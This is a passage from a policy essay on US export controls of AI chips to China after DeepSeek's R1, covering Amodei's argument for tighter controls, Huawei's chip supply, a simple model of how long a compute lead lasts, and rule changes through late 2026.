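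Allen's second objection is that Zhang does not ask how far China would have got with unlimited chips. He thinks it "entirely possible" that China would already have been ahead. Nobody can test this, and it is as much a guess as Zhang's claim. But DeepSeek's engineers would have been just as talented with more chips, so Zhang needs to explain why they would have achieved less.

Allen's last point is that every chip Nvidia sold in China would have been one fewer for someone else, usually an American company, because Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner in 2024 at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to take their money. Allen's argument is good only as long as the shortage lasts.

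### Liang's complaint

The favourite evidence among defenders of the controls is a July 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money was not his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said this six months before R1 made the controls a topic of public argument, and a Chinese executive gains little by telling people at home that American sanctions are working.

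Liang's remark shows that he wanted chips he could not buy, but not how much the lack of them slowed DeepSeek. Ellison and Musk could have made a similar complaint that year, even though they faced no sanctions.

Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing as foreign ones for the same result. CSIS attributes this gap to using H800s instead of H100s, but that can't explain a fourfold gap for V3. DeepSeek's H800s did useful arithmetic at about 23 percent of their top speed while training V3. H100s have the same top speed, so they would have had to reach 92 percent of it to be four times as fast, which is far above what anyone achieves in practice. A twofold gap would require 46 percent, which is possible. Liang may have been including other weaknesses of Chinese companies, such as poorer training data.

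The shortage probably did more damage after R1's release than before. When millions of people tried DeepSeek's app, the company had outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it had too few chips to serve everyone. Training a model takes a fixed amount of computing, while serving it takes more with every user, so a company can have enough chips to build an excellent model but too few to sell it widely.

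### Amodei's case for tighter controls

Amodei published the fullest argument that R1 strengthened the case for controls. He had called for stricter ones a few weeks earlier, so R1 did not bring him to this view. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. Developers spend what they save through better methods on training more capable models, so total spending keeps rising.
2. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
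3. Several American companies will have that many chips. Chinese companies will have them only if they can import them, because China's own chips are too weak and too few.
4. If China does get millions of chips, both countries will have such AI, and China may put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead.
5. If it does not, only the United States and its allies will have it. They could then use AI to build better AI, which might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.
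6. Only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips.

He cited this difference in scale in answer to people who said R1 proved the controls useless. He did not believe the controls were designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion in trade, but probably not $10 billion, and not $100 billion. He found DeepSeek's mix of chips encouraging, since without controls the company would presumably have bought only H100s. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well.

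Anthropic benefits from this policy because it competes with DeepSeek and needs Nvidia's chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy organisation that also supports the controls, predicted in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* that lifting them would raise chip prices for American companies. Amodei said that he did not regard DeepSeek as an adversary and objected to what the Chinese government might do with its work. He may be sincere, but his proposal would also hold down Anthropic's costs.

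His sixth step was doubtful when he wrote it, because China had another source of chips. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had used shell companies to order chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei obtained more than two million processor dies this way. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs two dies, and about three-quarters of the chips survive assembly, so the dies would yield about 750,000 chips. DeepSeek reportedly found the 910C unattractive for training but about 60 percent as good as an H100 at running a finished model, which would make the stock equivalent to about 450,000 H100s for that purpose. Huawei would find it hard to replace these dies, because only about a fifth of those made by SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, worked fully.

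### How long an advantage in chips lasts

R1's efficient methods make each chip more valuable, and supporters of the controls often say this makes the controls more important. But chips become more valuable in both China and the United States, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could use them on far more chips.

Suppose that American developers train their models with $r$ times as much computing as Chinese ones, that everyone has the same methods, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of $g$ each year. Chinese developers then reach the American level after

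$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

years. If $r$ is 10 and $g$ is 6, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the American lead is about 15 months. If $r$ is 3, it is about seven. A cheap method that both sides adopt leaves $r$ unchanged, so it neither weakens nor strengthens the controls. A faster yearly rate of improvement does weaken them. At Amodei's own guess of 4 for $g$, a tenfold advantage would last 20 months, five months longer than at 6.

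Under this model, controls can keep China some distance behind, but they can't deny it any particular ability for long. Allen similarly concludes in his report that controls can at best "slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

The model also suggests a test of whether chips matter as much as Amodei thinks. If they do, the lag should grow a year or two after China's supply shrinks, once older stocks no longer suffice for the newest models, and fall again after the supply recovers. If cleverness can replace chips, the lag should not change with the supply. R1 came only 14 months after the October 2023 rule took effect, which was too early for this test. A proper test would also have to account for how many chips Chinese companies were renting abroad or buying from smugglers, and how much they were learning from American models. Otherwise, the effects of gaps in the controls could be mistaken for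 evidence that chips do not matter.

### Changes to the controls since R1

On 13 January 2025, a week before R1, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that treated groups of countries differently, and it also covered the parameters of some AI models. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

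Trump's policy on sales to China then changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration halts sales of the H20 |
| July 2025 | It lets Nvidia resume them |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to consider sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, case by case |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| 19 November 2026 | A rule on remote access to chips takes effect |

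Amodei got the H20 ban he had asked for, but it lasted only three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A year after R1, BIS was willing to license the H200, a much stronger chip. The sales came with conditions, including that the chips pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Huang had lobbied for the sales. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

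By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell. These figures come from a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But in July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

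By then the Chinese government was limiting the trade too, because it wanted its companies to rely less on American technology. When the first deliveries came in August, companies had to keep most of their allowances, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

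Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Presumably, either most of the chips in Hong Kong had not yet been counted as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

Huang resigned in mid-November amid allegations of an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms. The US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Within a week, BIS (2026) issued a rule against remote access, which had let Chinese companies use advanced chips in other countries over the internet without importing them. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

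Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with. An H800 doing 1,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second scores 12,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 1,000 H800s, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

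The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned businesses there. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

In early December 2026, Chinese companies could legally receive H200s only under individual licences, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "proper chip restrictions" were in place. Many in Congress disagreed. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that one would ban sales of Blackwell chips,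 the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that another would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

### Amodei's forecast at the end of 2026

China probably now has the "millions of chips" that Amodei worried about, counting every AI chip. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s there in 2024 alone, and Huawei could build hundreds of thousands of its own chips from the dies it got from TSMC. But most of these are poorly suited to training, and no Chinese developer is known to have a million chips of the quality Amodei meant.

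Sales figures suggest that the gap in new hardware is very wide. Nvidia earned about $17 billion from Chinese customers in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 percent of its revenue. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its latest quarter was about 2 percent of that quarter's revenue. The two figures cover slightly different products and omit smuggled and rented chips, but these limitations are unlikely to account for such a large fall. Much of the fall is due to the Chinese government, which in 2026 turned away chips that Washington had agreed to sell. Amodei had argued as if American controls were the only barrier.

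The same import limits weaken the case for selling. FAI expected that, without controls, Chinese state companies and the army would hoard chips and China would soon pass the United States. The H200 licences loosened the controls much less than FAI had in mind, but the hoarding did not begin. The limits also weaken Huang's argument, since American companies can't keep a market whose government is pushing them out. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* suggests that the controls "supercharged" China's drive to make its own chips. They may have sped it up, but Beijing had ordered government agencies to replace foreign technology before the United States restricted any AI chips in 2022, and it kept pursuing that goal when better American chips became available.

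So far the chip gap has not produced the gap in ability that Amodei predicted. Chinese models were one to nine months behind American ones throughout 2025 and 2026, with no lasting increase in the lag. But his forecast period has another year left, and his conditions were never really met, because Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad until November 2026. They may also have made up for the chips they lacked by training on American models' outputs.

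Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since given sceptics of the controls a better argument than R1. It disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10^26 operations would take about 84 million chip-hours, which about 39,000 H800s could provide in three months. That is within the "few tens of thousands" of chips that Amodei thought the controls could not keep from China.

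Amodei's "millions" of chips may still be about right for a company that has to discover the methods for itself. A final training run of 10^26 operations is about 30 times the size of V3's, and it is only a small part of a developer's chip needs, which include research and serving the model. If those needs grow in proportion to the run, the company would need 30 times DeepSeek's estimated 50,000 chips, or 1.5 million. A company that can copy the methods needs far fewer, so chip controls work best when American methods stay secret. DeepSeek's habit of publishing its own methods makes that harder.

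### Whether one can oppose rules on models and support rules on chips

Some people argue that regulating American AI models would make the US lose the race with China, but that restricting American chip sales will help the US win it. These positions seem inconsistent, since both policies regulate American companies.

It is inconsistent to support chip controls while objecting to AI regulation because it costs American companies money. Reporting under the Biden order would have cost the whole industry about $1.5 million a year, based on the Commerce Department's estimate of the hours needed. The chip controls put at risk the $17 billion a year that Nvidia was earning in China, though it could sell many of those chips elsewhere while the shortage lasted. The latest chip rule alone is 132 pages long (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*) and requires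 data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

Opposing rules on AI models while supporting chip export controls is coherent if all that matters is the US lead over China in AI. By that standard, a rule does harm if it slows American developers and good if it slows Chinese ones, whatever it costs Nvidia. This reasoning assumes that rules on models noticeably slow American developers, that chip controls noticeably slow Chinese developers, and that the controls do not slow American developers by a similar amount, for example by leaving Nvidia less money for research.

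The evidence for the first premise is weak, at least for reporting duties and short reviews. The second premise is plausible for the rules since October 2023, but the measured lag does not confirm it. The third seems likely to hold while Nvidia can sell everything it makes. The law also separates chips from models less clearly than the argument does, since the Diffusion Rule covered some models' parameters and the government used export-control powers to take Fable 5 offline.

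R1 makes this combination harder to defend. Sacks's conclusion depends on the American lead being fragile, and people who agree with him often cite R1's low cost to show that a small company can catch up without the best chips. If that is true, withholding those chips will not hold China back for long. But if chips are decisive, R1's low cost matters much less, and the controls give American developers a large enough lead to accept some delay. For example, if the controls slowed Chinese progress by a tenth, the lead would grow by 1.2 months a year, which would make up for a single 30-day delay in ten months.

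Amodei's combination of views avoids this difficulty. He wants chip controls, and Anthropic has proposed that the government be able to block models that fail safety tests. On his premises, the controls create the US lead and the tests use up some of it. The plan fails if too many chips get past the controls, because the United States would then not have enough time for the tests.

The Trump administration's policy in the first half of 2026 is the hardest to reconcile with talk of a race with China. In May Trump called off an order on voluntary model reviews because he did not want to jeopardise the American lead, and by then BIS had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for companies with Chinese ties. Those decisions are consistent only if selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, as Huang maintained, but Beijing was already refusing to let most of the chips in.
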